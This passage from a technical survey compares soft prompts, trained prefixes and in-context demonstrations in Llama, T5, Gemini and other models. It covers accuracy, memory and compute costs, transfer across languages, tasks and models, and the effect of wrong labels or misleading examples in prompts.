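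With relatively few examples, demonstrations generally beat LoRA, and on most of the tasks LoRA never caught up even with more data. Full fine-tuning usually did best, but only with far more examples than fit in the prompt. Bertsch and colleagues did not train soft prompts, but LoRA beat them in most of the earlier comparisons, so a soft prompt might well have lost to a thousand demonstrations too, though this is a guess.

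They suspect that the model mostly looks up relevant examples in a long prompt rather than working out a rule from all of them together. To test this, they let each demonstration attend only to others nearby, while the new item could still attend to all of them. Accuracy hardly changed. Looking up examples would also explain why retrieval matters less in long prompts, which probably already contain something similar to the new item. On a task with 77 kinds of banking question, retrieved demonstrations beat random ones by 51.5 points when the prompt held one example, but by only 4.9 when it held 1,500.

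Order also matters less in long prompts. Shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed fewer than half as many predictions as shuffling ten. But grouping 1,169 demonstrations by label still lowered accuracy by 25.7 points on the 151-label task, so a developer who exports examples from a sorted spreadsheet should shuffle them first.

Stronger models seem to gain less from extra demonstrations. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1 405B stopped improving early on the 151-label task, and some of their improvement came from producing fewer invalid labels. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), going from 8 demonstrations to 512 raised accuracy by about 1.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 4.7% for GPT-5-mini.

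Results also depend on the type of task. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) tested 12 models and found that the best did well with prompts of up to 64,000 tokens on tasks where a few similar examples are enough, but many got much worse at 16,000 tokens on tasks that require understanding all the examples. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that choosing similar demonstrations fails for reasoning problems, and treats the order of demonstrations as something like a curriculum. In *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), performance improved most consistently on open-ended tasks as the number of demonstrations rose from 4 to 128, probably because the longer answers in these tasks contain more to learn from.

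Training on more examples can help a model even when adding them to its prompt does not. On eight BIG-Bench Hard tasks, Lu and colleagues found that Llama 3-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 48.7% with 25 demonstrations in the prompt to 46.5% with 100. When they turned the same demonstrations into a prefix and trained it for 40 passes, accuracy rose from 54.9% with 25 to 62.6% with 100.

### Memory and computation for each request

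A language model stores the keys and values of every position it has processed, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for each new token. This store is the KV cache. In Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 layers, 1,024 numbers per key or value and two bytes per number, one position takes

32 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KB

The table compares a soft prompt with a set of demonstrations in this model. The last row assumes two operations per weight for every token, the rule of thumb Liu and colleagues use in their cost estimates.

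| | 20 virtual tokens | 2,000 tokens of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values in memory | 2.6 MB | 262 MB |
| File on disk | 164 KB | 8 KB |
| Operations to process the prompt once | 0.32 trillion | 32 trillion |

The demonstrations take a hundred times as much memory as the soft prompt, but one copy adds less than 2% to the 16 GB that the model's weights take. Memory becomes a problem when every request needs its own copy, as it does with retrieved demonstrations. After loading the weights, an 80 GB GPU has room for about 230 simultaneous requests, each with 2,000 tokens of retrieved demonstrations and a 100-token item. It has room for about 4,900 if the requests share one soft prompt instead. Other demands on memory would lower both numbers.

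In 2022, the main objection to running a model with demonstrations was the computation it took. Liu and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 used 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per prediction, over a thousand times T-Few's 1.1 × 10¹². For each prediction, GPT-3 had to process 41 demonstrations of 98 tokens, plus 103 tokens for the new item and its possible answers.

Prompt caching avoids most of this work. Because the demonstrations come before the new item, their keys and values are the same every time, so a server can compute them once and reuse them. Liu and colleagues found that caching would cut GPT-3's computation by a factor of about 41, leaving it at about 32 times T-Few's. The remaining gap comes entirely from the models. GPT-3 has 16 times as many weights as T0, and T0 sends each token through only half of its weights. If both methods had used the same model, caching would have removed nearly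 all of the difference.

They also pointed out that the stored keys and values could take up over 144 GB of memory for GPT-3 with 32 demonstrations of 512 tokens each. The same number of tokens takes about 2.1 GB in Llama 3.1 8B, because it has fewer layers and far fewer key and value numbers in each, and because the GPT-3 estimate assumed four bytes per number instead of two.

A rough calculation for Llama 3.1 8B shows how much caching affects the choice between the two methods. Suppose a developer trains a soft prompt of 20 virtual tokens on 32 items of 100 tokens each, going through them 100 times. Training takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations by Liu and colleagues' rule of six operations per weight for each token. If the server would otherwise process 2,000 tokens of demonstrations afresh for every item, the soft prompt saves that many operations in about 600 requests. If the server caches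 the demonstrations, the soft prompt saves only the work of attending to 1,980 extra positions, so saving the same amount takes about 180,000 requests.

Caching requires prompts that begin with exactly the same tokens, so the model has to reprocess demonstrations that change with every item, as retrieved ones do. In long prompts, a developer can avoid this by caching one fixed set of random demonstrations, which lowers accuracy by only a few points compared with retrieval.

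Customers of closed models pay by the token, and providers usually charge less for cached tokens than for new ones. If the discount were 90%, a request with 2,000 cached tokens and 100 new ones would cost as much as 300 new tokens instead of 2,100. These customers can't use soft prompts, so the discount mainly affects how many demonstrations they include.

Demonstrations add computation even when cached, because every new token must attend to them. In Llama 3.1 8B, 2,000 cached positions add about 7% to the computation for each new token. With 100,000 positions, attending to them takes over three times as much computation as the rest of the model. Bertsch and colleagues therefore note that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be better than prompting with 1,000 when running cost is the priority.

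### Training a short prefix to replace a long text

In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) found that the peak rate at which an 8-billion-parameter Llama produced tokens on one H100 GPU fell by a factor of 77 as the context grew from 1,000 tokens to 120,000. They shrank the cache by training a prefix, called a Cartridge, to take the place of a long text such as a company's annual report. The Cartridge contains keys and values for far fewer positions than the text, and the model stays frozen.

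A prefix trained to predict the text word for word memorised it almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but the model then answered other kinds of questions about the text badly. Eyuboglu and colleagues instead have the model write questions and answers about short sections of the text. They then train the prefix so that the model's next-token probabilities match those it gives when it can read the section itself.

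Averaged over their tests, the prefixes matched the quality of the full text with 38.6 times less memory, and the server could produce 26.4 times as many tokens per second. The memory saving ranged from about 10 times on patient records to 100 times on scientific papers. Starting values also affected accuracy. On the patient records, accuracy was 29.9% when the prefix started from random numbers, 51.3% when it started from the keys and values of random tokens, and 55.3% when it started from those of the text's opening tokens.

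Training one of these prefixes for the 8-billion-parameter model takes about 30 minutes on eight H100s, or four GPU hours. If the prefix makes the server 26.4 times faster, it saves compute overall once answering the questions about that text without it would have taken a little over four GPU hours. The 26.4 figure applies to a server with many users who each ask about a different text, so every text has to get that much use. The same method might also compress a thousand demonstrations, since they too make a long text, but Eyuboglu and colleagues tested it on documents, not on sets of labelled examples.

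The refined prefixes of Lu and colleagues keep one position for every token of the demonstrations, so they don't save memory in this way. On BIG-Bench Hard that is about 890 positions, which would take 117 MB in Llama 3.1 8B. The prefixes take as much memory and compute to run as cached demonstrations, and the training improves only accuracy.

### The cost of preparing a prompt

Preparation can take seconds or days. Lu and colleagues trained an ordinary soft prompt for a BIG-Bench Hard task in 7 seconds on one A100 GPU. Liu and colleagues trained T-Few for a task in half an hour, which cost about $2 in 2022. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports about 120 GPU hours per soft prompt on older V100s.

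Their study is unusual in recording the cost of three ways to prepare a prompt for the same job. The models had to predict facts such as a person's income or credit risk from a few details, while giving men and women the favourable label about equally often. The soft prompts had 50 virtual tokens and were trained on 1,000 items that the model itself had labelled, with a loss that penalised treating men and women differently. For text prompts, a language model rewrote a fairness instruction 100 times, guided by the results of earlier versions. For demonstrations, a program chose examples similar to each person and of the same sex, and varied the share of favourable labels among them.

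The text-prompt search took about 35 GPU hours for each model and dataset. The demonstrations took about 60 for each random seed, which covered 36 combinations of shares for men and women. Six runs over the data, one for each share, would cover all 36 with less work, because the share for women affects only the prompts about women.

The table shows the results for Mistral 7B. The first number in each cell is accuracy. The second is the lower group's rate of favourable labels divided by the higher group's, so 1 means equal rates.

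| Dataset | Untuned | Text-prompt search | Selected demonstrations | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.83 / 0.36 | 0.81 / 0.55 | 0.80 / 0.93 | 0.75 / 0.90 |
| German Credit (credit risk) | 0.62 / 0.82 | 0.70 / 0.90 | 0.57 / 0.95 | 0.65 / 0.97 |
| ACS Coverage (public health insurance) | 0.67 / 0.49 | 0.66 / 0.94 | 0.66 / 0.93 | 0.56 / 0.92 |
| ACS Income (income) | 0.76 / 0.86 | 0.71 / 0.92 | 0.76 / 0.99 | 0.75 / 0.85 |

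The soft prompt used the most computation and did worse than the selected demonstrations on both measures in three of the four datasets. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that this was because it was sensitive to training settings or because the model's own labels were imperfect. The demonstrations relied on the same kind of labels, so the training settings are the more likely cause. The equality figures make all three methods look somewhat fairer than they are, because the researchers used the test items to pick the fairest prompts.

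These hours include testing many candidates, so they reflect the time needed to develop a prompt more than the time for one training run. They exclude the work of finding out what a finished soft prompt makes the model do, and they exclude later use. In later use the methods rank differently, because a server can cache the soft prompt or the improved instruction but not demonstrations that differ from person to person.

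## Does the learned steering carry over to new inputs, tasks and models?

A soft prompt usually keeps working when the inputs change moderately, such as from encyclopedia passages to exam texts. It carries over less reliably when the standard of judgement changes, and it fails on a different model unless someone trains it further. People use "generalise" for all three, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. Any language model can take demonstrations as input, but it is harder to tell whether they carry over better than soft prompts, because most studies compare each method with training the model's weights instead of comparing the two methods directly.

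### Questions and sentences from a new source

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit a method and the data it is later applied to. Lester and colleagues created one by training T5 on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and testing it on six other question-answering datasets. They used only SQuAD scores to decide when to stop training, so the new data did not influence either method. The table gives average F1.

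| Dataset | Source of the texts | Fine-tuning | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (no shift) | Wikipedia | 94.9 | 94.8 |
| TextbookQA | Textbooks | 54.3 | 66.8 |
| BioASQ | Biomedicine | 77.9 | 79.1 |
| RACE | Exams | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| RE | Wikipedia | 88.4 | 88.8 |
| DuoRC | Films | 68.9 | 67.7 |
| DROP | Wikipedia | 68.9 | 67.1 |

Across the six new datasets, the soft prompt averaged 71.7 and fine-tuning 69.7, but TextbookQA accounts for the whole difference. On the other five, the soft prompt averaged 72.7 and fine-tuning 72.8. Lester and colleagues say that soft prompts gain more when the shift is larger, and they point out that DROP, where fine-tuning scored higher, comes from Wikipedia, as SQuAD does. DuoRC doesn't fit this pattern, since its texts are about films and fine-tuning scored higher there too.

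They also tested transfer between two paraphrase tasks. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. In MRPC, it judges whether two sentences from news articles mean the same thing. A soft prompt trained on QQP got 76.3% of MRPC right, while a model fine-tuned on QQP got 73.1%. In the other direction, the two methods were nearly level, at 75.4% and 74.9%.

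Their explanation is that a frozen model keeps its general understanding of language, while a fine-tuned model can learn to rely on words that happen to predict the answer in one dataset. Prefix tuning's small lead on unseen XSum topics is consistent with this. If the explanation is right, soft prompts with fewer trained numbers should also transfer better, which experiments across languages have tested.

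### Training in English and working in other languages

Vu, Barua and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation*, trained mT5, a multilingual version of T5, to summarise English how-to guides and then gave it guides in 17 other languages. They tested five model sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters. They scored the summaries with a form of ROUGE that counts pieces of words, because languages such as Thai and Chinese don't put spaces between words. The table gives some results for the largest model.

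| Language | Fine-tuning | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|
| English (no shift) | 46.7 | 43.4 |
| French | 35.5 | 37.4 |
| Dutch | 30.9 | 35.1 |
| Vietnamese | 34.0 | 38.0 |
| Thai | 30.1 | 37.4 |
| Japanese | 29.8 | 27.0 |
| Hindi | 23.1 | 17.9 |
| Chinese | 40.8 | 31.9 |

The soft prompt did better than fine-tuning in 11 of the 17 new languages, and its average over all 17 was 0.8 points higher. With the smallest model, fine-tuning did better in 16. Vu and colleagues conclude that large models with soft prompts do best on languages distant from English, such as Thai. The full results support this only weakly, since Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, which are also distant, and Dutch, which is closely related to English, don't fit the pattern.

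Fine-tuning did worse mainly because the model wrote English when it should have written another language. According to a language detector, the largest model wrote Russian 57.5% of the time after fine-tuning and 84.4% with a soft prompt. Two of the researchers, native speakers of Vietnamese and Hindi, each read 50 summaries from both methods. The fine-tuned model often switched between English and the other language within a sentence. If a reader mentally translated the English words into Vietnamese, the two methods' summaries were about equally good, so much of the gap in ROUGE reflects the choice of language.

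Soft prompts caused the same problem to a lesser degree. The longer Vu and colleagues trained a soft prompt on English, the more unwanted English the model produced and the worse its Russian and Thai summaries became. When the model was supposed to summarize in Hindi, some training runs produced summaries almost entirely in English. Deleting the soft prompt restores the original model, but while it is in place, a prompt trained on one narrow task can have side effects on others.

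Prompt length also mattered. Lengthening the prompt from 1 virtual token to 10 raised the Thai score by 4.8 points, although the model wrote Thai less consistently. Lengthening it to 100 lowered both the score and the consistency. This supports the idea that training few numbers protects against overfitting, but a very short prompt doesn't capture the task as well.

These scores are somewhat optimistic. Vu and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps and, for each language, reported the one that did best on 250 labelled examples in that language. A developer without labelled Thai examples, for instance, could not use this method to decide when to stop training.

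They tried two remedies. The first made 1% of the training data unlabelled text in the target language, which always reduced the amount of English in the output but didn't always improve the soft prompt's summaries. The second built the soft prompt from two halves of 50 virtual tokens, one for the language and one for the task. After training the task half on English summaries, they replaced the English language half with one for another language, such as Thai. This helped a lot in smaller models but not in the largest. Training on labelled summaries in all the languages still gave scores 5.8 points higher in Vietnamese and 12.8 points higher in Thai than the best transfer from English.

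The advantage mostly disappears when the task is classification or finding an answer in a passage. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the largest model scored 85.6% in Arabic after fine-tuning and 81.5% with a soft prompt. On questions about Arabic passages, the F1 scores were 88.6 and 83.6. These tasks need only a label or a phrase copied from the passage, so the model has little chance to answer in English by mistake.

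Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Tuning for Cross-Lingual Transfer*, found that freezing the model helped on topic classification. They trained either the soft prompt alone or the soft prompt and the model together, using eight English examples for each of seven topics, and tested each model in up to 38 languages. Freezing the model gave higher average accuracy across languages for all four models, which had between 560 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

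The smallest model, BLOOM-560M, gives the clearest evidence about transfer because its frozen and unfrozen versions scored almost the same in English, at 74.6% and 75.0%. The frozen version scored higher in Vietnamese (68.1% against 46.1%) and Arabic (70.2% against 55.5%), but lower in Marathi (28.3% against 34.7%). Freezing BLOOM-1.1B raised its English score from 69.4% to 75.1%, so part of its gain in other languages may come from learning the task better rather than from better transfer.

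The unfrozen version may also be a weak baseline. Its learning rate for BLOOM was 0.000001, compared with 0.1 for the frozen version. With 56 examples in batches of 8, 20 passes give only 140 steps, so its soft prompt probably changed very little. Vu and colleagues had far more training data and much larger models, which may explain why fine-tuning did so much better in their classification tests. Both studies found that overly long soft prompts transfer worse.

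### Demonstrations compared with weight training

*Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) compared demonstrations with fine-tuning, using the same 16 examples and the same OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, for both. Earlier studies had found that demonstrations handled distribution shifts better, but they had compared GPT-3 given demonstrations with fine-tuned models hundreds of times smaller.

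In their main task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. It can often get this right by checking whether the two sentences use the same words. The shifted test set, HANS, contains pairs on which that shortcut fails. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" use the same words, but neither follows from the other.

At 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning beat demonstrations on HANS by 11 percentage points with examples from a dataset called RTE, and by 8 with examples from another, MNLI. At 30 billion, demonstrations were 2 points ahead with RTE examples, and the two methods tied with MNLI examples. The fine-tuned models in these comparisons were chosen by their scores on ordinary test items. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning also wins at 30 billion parameters, but in their main comparison they chose the fine-tuned models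 by their scores on the shifted data. They found that 50 shifted examples were enough to make that choice, so a developer who has 50 could do the same. On their other task, recognising paraphrases, most models did no better with either method than they would have by always giving the more common answer.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with a different kind of material in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts or put those facts in its prompt. One fact was "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test asked whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. Other tests required combining two facts, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", to conclude that all troff are yomp.

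Putting the training data in the prompt worked better overall than fine-tuning on it. The largest difference was on descriptions of fictional celebrities, where the name came first in the training data and last in the test. The model was almost always right with the descriptions in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning on them, because it favored names that had appeared at the end of a sentence in training. The prompt's advantage was moderate on a large set of linked facts about invented categories, and nearly vanished for categories the training data mentioned only once.

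Lampinen and colleagues had the model write out what followed from the facts and added this to the training data. Fine-tuning then worked much better, and in some tests it beat prompting. Eyuboglu and colleagues found something similar with trained prefixes. With a prefix, the model answered questions about a document well only if the prefix had been trained on questions and answers that the model had written. How broadly trained vectors generalise may therefore depend as much on how the training data present the material as on whether the weights are frozen.

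These results can't be combined with those of Lester and colleagues to show that soft prompts transfer better than demonstrations. Fine-tuning would have to serve as the common point of comparison, and it means something different in each study. Lester and colleagues trained T5 on whole datasets, Mosbach and colleagues trained OPT on 16 examples, and Lampinen and colleagues trained Gemini on facts. A soft prompt might not learn its own task from 16 examples, since 32 were often too few on SST-2. Most of the prompts in the Gemini experiments also held statements of fact, with no labelled demonstrations. A useful test would compare a soft prompt with a set of demonstrations, using the same model, examples and shifted test data.

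### From easy judgements to hard ones

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested both methods on the same shifts, though not on equal terms. They were interested in how to supervise models on very hard questions whose answers people can't reliably check. Developers may have to train a model on answers that people can check and rely on what it learned to carry over. The goal in training is for the model to prefer the response that follows the instruction, but in easy examples that response is often also, for instance, the more helpful or the more predictable one. A model that has learned to prefer helpful or predictable responses instead will do well until it meets examples where those aren't the responses that follow the instruction.

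The study tests reward models, which take two responses to an instruction and predict which follows it better. Clymer and colleagues built 69 shifts, each pairing a source dataset for training with a target dataset for testing, and chose 15 difficult ones as a benchmark. One shift goes from easy programming problems to hard ones. Another trains on ordinary instructions and tests on instructions that mention a reward for disobeying, such as $100 for answering in capital letters when the instruction forbids it. In a third, the better response is always the shorter one in training and the longer one in the test. This third shift reverses the standard of judgement, whereas the ToxiGen test used new texts but kept the standard the same.

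The benchmark uses two scores:

elicitation = S / T

differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

S is the accuracy on the target data after training on the source data. T is the best accuracy any method reaches when trained on the target data, and it represents what the model can do. Z is the accuracy without training, when a program picks the response to which the model gives the higher average probability per token. Dividing by T avoids penalizing a method for the model's limits, and subtracting Z removes the accuracy the model already had without training.

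For example, Clymer and colleagues trained LLaMA-30B with LoRA to judge Python code and tested it on questions that invite common misconceptions. Its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 40.7% before training and 93.9% after training on such questions. Elicitation is 58.8 / 93.9, or 63%, and differential elicitation is (58.8 − 40.7) / 93.9, or 19%.

The seven methods tested include prompt tuning and a prompt with five demonstrations. The table gives results for the 15 difficult shifts, where average differential elicitation can be at most about 48%. The last column gives accuracy when training and test data are of the same kind.

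| Method | Differential elicitation | Accuracy with no shift |
|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 12% | 86% |
| LoRA | 4% | 94% |
| Five demonstrations | 1% | 61% |
| No training | 0% | 55% |
| Soft prompt | −1% | 84% |
| Guessing | −1% | 50% |

The soft prompt judged the kind of example it was trained on with 84% accuracy, but on average the training gave no benefit after the shift. Clymer and colleagues had cited the 2021 T5 results as a sign that prompt tuning generalises well, but their test doesn't support that. The best method, Mass Mean Shift, finds the average difference between the model's internal activations for good and bad responses, then checks which of two new responses lies further in that direction. It doesn't train a prompt or weights. Even this method did about as well as guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15 shifts.

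LoRA's lead over the soft prompt is less certain than the table suggests. Prompt tuning ran for only 100 steps and was already ten points behind without any shift, so it may have needed more training. An appendix lists LoRA's scores on the separate shifts, which average 8%, not 4%, but it doesn't list the soft prompt's.

The result for demonstrations is even weaker evidence of how well they generalise. The other trained methods produced a score for each response, but with demonstrations the program picked the more probable response, as it did without training. The five examples changed very little, and accuracy with and without them had a correlation of 0.94 across the shifts. It would have been fairer to show the model comparisons with the correct choice marked, then ask it directly which response was better.

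Clymer and colleagues also found that, on most of the shifts they examined, replacing about 6 of 650 training examples with target examples completely changed how LoRA training generalised. On the shift from short answers to long ones, however, the model kept preferring short answers even when 10% of its training examples came from the target. They did not repeat the experiment with soft prompts.

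### Moving a prompt to another model

A user can copy demonstrations from one model to another unchanged, but a soft prompt fits a new model only if its vectors are the same length as that model's embeddings. Even when the lengths match, the soft prompt was trained against different weights, so a direction that makes one model answer with a topic may not do so in another.

In *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much is lost in the transfer and proposed a way to recover it. Their three-step method, POST, is for customers who want a soft prompt for a company's large model without handing over their private training data.

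1. The company makes a small version of its model by distillation, which trains the small model to match the large one's output probabilities. It sends the small model to the customer.
2. The customer trains a soft prompt of 100 virtual tokens on the small model with the private data and sends back only the vectors.
3. The company uses these vectors as starting values for a soft prompt on the large model and trains them further on public data.

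The public data can come from a different task, so their labels are no use in the third step. Instead, training minimises

L = (1 − α) L₁ + α L₂

L₁ measures how far the large model's output with its soft prompt is from the small model's output with the customer's soft prompt. L₂ compares the changes that the two soft prompts make to their models' outputs. L₂ matters because the small model is often wrong, and copying its answers would make the large model wrong too. A larger α gives more weight to L₂.

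The table gives accuracy for Llama-2-7B. Wang, Xu and colleagues made the small model by reducing Llama-2-7B from 32 layers to 2. The tasks are two kinds of sentiment classification (SST-2 and Tweet), classifying news by topic (AriseTV), and judging whether a phrase expresses a positive or negative opinion (MPQA).

| Prompt and model | SST-2 | Tweet | AriseTV | MPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, no soft prompt | 78.7 | 44.5 | 76.6 | 53.1 |
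| Small model with its soft prompt | 78.8 | 54.1 | 77.9 | 83.8 |
| Same soft prompt, moved unchanged | 55.3 | 41.7 | 54.2 | 33.0 |
| Soft prompt after POST | 90.0 | 61.2 | 86.7 | 87.4 |
| Soft prompt trained on the large model | 94.8 | 72.0 | 93.5 | 92.4 |

On all four tasks, moving the soft prompt unchanged was worse than using none, even though the small model was derived from the large one. POST recovered much of the loss but stayed 5 to 11 points below a soft prompt trained directly on the large model. The table shows results for the better of two public datasets for each task. With the other dataset, the score on MPQA was only 76.2%, lower than the small model's score on its own. The company can't tell in advance which dataset will work better because it has no private examples to test on, but data from a similar type of task usually gave the best results.

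POST helped less when the model had to write out an answer. The task was to find a film's director or genre in a description. Accuracy on directors rose from 70.8% without a soft prompt to 75.7%, compared with 92.3% for direct training. On genres it rose from 51.3% to 61.4%, compared with 89.4%.

Transfer also depends on how closely the two models are related. Wang, Xu and colleagues trained a second small model with the same design and starting weights, but on ordinary text and without distillation. Soft prompts worked about equally well on both small models for most tasks. But after transfer to the large model, prompts from the undistilled model scored 15.5 points lower on Tweet and 16.1 points lower on AriseTV than prompts from the distilled one. Transfer between unrelated models from different companies would presumably be harder still.

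The method can save computation even for a single task if the dataset is large. With GPT-2 XL, training a soft prompt for SST-2 directly took 2,660 minutes on one A100, while training it on the small model and transferring it took 409. Distillation took another 1,203 minutes, so the method still saved more than 1,000 minutes in total. For AriseTV, which has less data, direct training took only 368 minutes, so distilling the model for that one task would take more time than it saved. The small model would have to be used for about six such tasks to save time overall.

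Text prompts are easier to reuse on another model, but reusing them doesn't always help. Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested a method that searches for a good text prompt on a small model and then uses it unchanged on Llama-2-7B. POST did better on six of seven datasets. On Tweet, the best transferred text prompt scored 43.4%, slightly less than the large model with no soft prompt. The comparison favours POST because it got thousands of further training steps on the large model, while the text prompts got none and came from very weak models. The text prompts were not sets of demonstrations, but demonstrations can also stop helping in a new model. T0, for example, did worse with demonstrations than without them.

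## What does reading the demonstrations tell a checker, and what does it miss?

Demonstrations are ordinary text, so anyone who has to approve a prompt can read them first. Reading them shows what the prompt contains but is a much weaker guide to what the model will do. A wrong label can have almost no effect, and a set of correct, harmless-looking examples can lower accuracy by more than 30 points.

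### What a checker can find

In the news prompt, a checker would notice at once if the central bank story were labeled Sports. A support desk prompt might contain a real customer's name and address, which the checker could remove. Slant is easiest to see across several examples, such as when every Business item is about a company losing money. None of this takes technical skill or access to the model's weights.

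A checker can also delete one example and run the same test items again. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define an example's usefulness in this way:

usefulness of example i = error rate without example i − error rate with all examples

Suppose a prompt with eight demonstrations has an error rate of 10%, and deleting the third demonstration lowers it to 7%. The third demonstration's usefulness is −3 points, so the prompt is better without it. Testing all eight takes nine runs over the test items, one with the full prompt and one with each demonstration deleted in turn.

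The result holds only for that model, those test items and the other demonstrations in the prompt. If two demonstrations have the same effect, deleting either one may change nothing, even though deleting both would. A complete test would try every possible selection of demonstrations, which means more than a million selections for 20 demonstrations. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) instead fits a simpler model that predicts performance from which demonstrations are included.

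### When a wrong label matters

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels of the 16 demonstrations in each prompt with random labels. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets. Performance usually fell by no more than 5 points, with an average drop of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

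When a task has two labels, half of the random labels are correct by chance. But even prompts with only wrong labels kept at least 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in three of four further tests. In the fourth, which used the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J for classification, these prompts lowered performance by nearly 10 points.

Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most tests. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly, as in the news example. The demonstrations evidently helped these models mainly by showing which labels exist and what the inputs look like. A checker who corrected every label in such a prompt might improve it very little.

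Later work found that labels often do matter. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipping the labels usually made performance significantly worse, provided the model could do the task with correct labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) tested whether models would follow flipped labels. In the demonstrations, they labelled positive film reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive". They scored the models' answers against the correct labels, so a model that follows the demonstrations should score below 50%.

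When every label in the demonstrations was flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while the original GPT-3 models fell no lower than guessing. Google's PaLM dropped to as little as 31%, but its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, stayed at or above the level of guessing. Instruction training doesn't always keep accuracy from falling below that level, since text-davinci-002 had also had some. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found that flipped labels affected larger models more than smaller ones, both with and without chat training.

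Small open models may follow flipped labels only part of the time. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | No demonstrations | 8 correct demonstrations | 8 with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| AG News (news topics) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 |
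| MNLI (whether one text follows from another) | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 69.5 | 79.3 | 52.8 |

On SST-2, the model followed the flipped labels about half the time and gave the true answer the other half. A checker who saw the flipped labels would know that something was wrong, but could not tell which answers they would change. On QQP, the model did much better with flipped demonstrations than with none, perhaps because they still showed the format and the kind of input. Krishna Kumar also reports that models never overrode the labels' usual meaning, but that measure counts only predictions that match both the true label and the flipped one. No prediction can match both, so the measure is always zero and only the accuracy figures are evidence here.

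### Correct examples that do harm

Qiu and colleagues tested prompts with only correct labels. They started with 32 demonstrations for SST-2 and replaced some with edited sentences such as "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", correctly labelled negative. When they replaced all 32, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 66.0%. Using neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east" as replacements lowered accuracy only mildly, so the loss doesn't come just from having fewer useful examples. They suggest that the model learns from the edited sentences to expect a reversal of meaning, even in reviews that don't contain one.

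The largest Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 models were almost unaffected. On hard logic problems with distracting facts added to all eight demonstrations, Qwen 3.5 27B fell from 87.1% to 86.6%, while the older Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 74.5% to 67.6%. Newer, larger models seem to be less affected, at least by the edits in this study.

A prompt can also cause errors because of what its examples have in common. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters eight demonstrations that were all labeled "cat", then tested them on descriptions of dogs. Accuracy was 12% or lower, compared with 51% to 86% when the prompt had equal numbers of both labels. With seven "cat" labels and one "dog", Qwen3-8B still got 42% right, but with eight "cat" labels it got none right. The three-example news prompt omits "World", which could cause the same kind of error, and a checker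 who examined each example separately would miss the omission.

The models in Liu's study seemed to treat the labels in the prompt as the full list of possible answers. When the labels were five nonsense words, four models gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Instruction-tuned models made the same mistake when they received the prompt as plain text. The usual chat format cut the gap to 18 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama, but the benefit varied between model families.

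### Order and favoured answers

A checker who reads the demonstrations can learn little about whether they are in a good order. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters the same four SST-2 demonstrations in different orders, and accuracy ranged from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model was biased toward labels that appeared often in the prompt or near its end. When three positive demonstrations were followed by a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative. It was also biased toward words that are common in ordinary text. On a set of encyclopedia entries split evenly among categories, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

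A checker can measure this bias with one extra query. Zhao and colleagues replaced the new review with "N/A", which should give each label a probability of 50%, but with one prompt the model gave "positive" 61.8%. Their correction divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A". If a real review gets 60% for positive and 40% for negative, the adjusted scores are 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05, so the answer changes to negative. The correction improved average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

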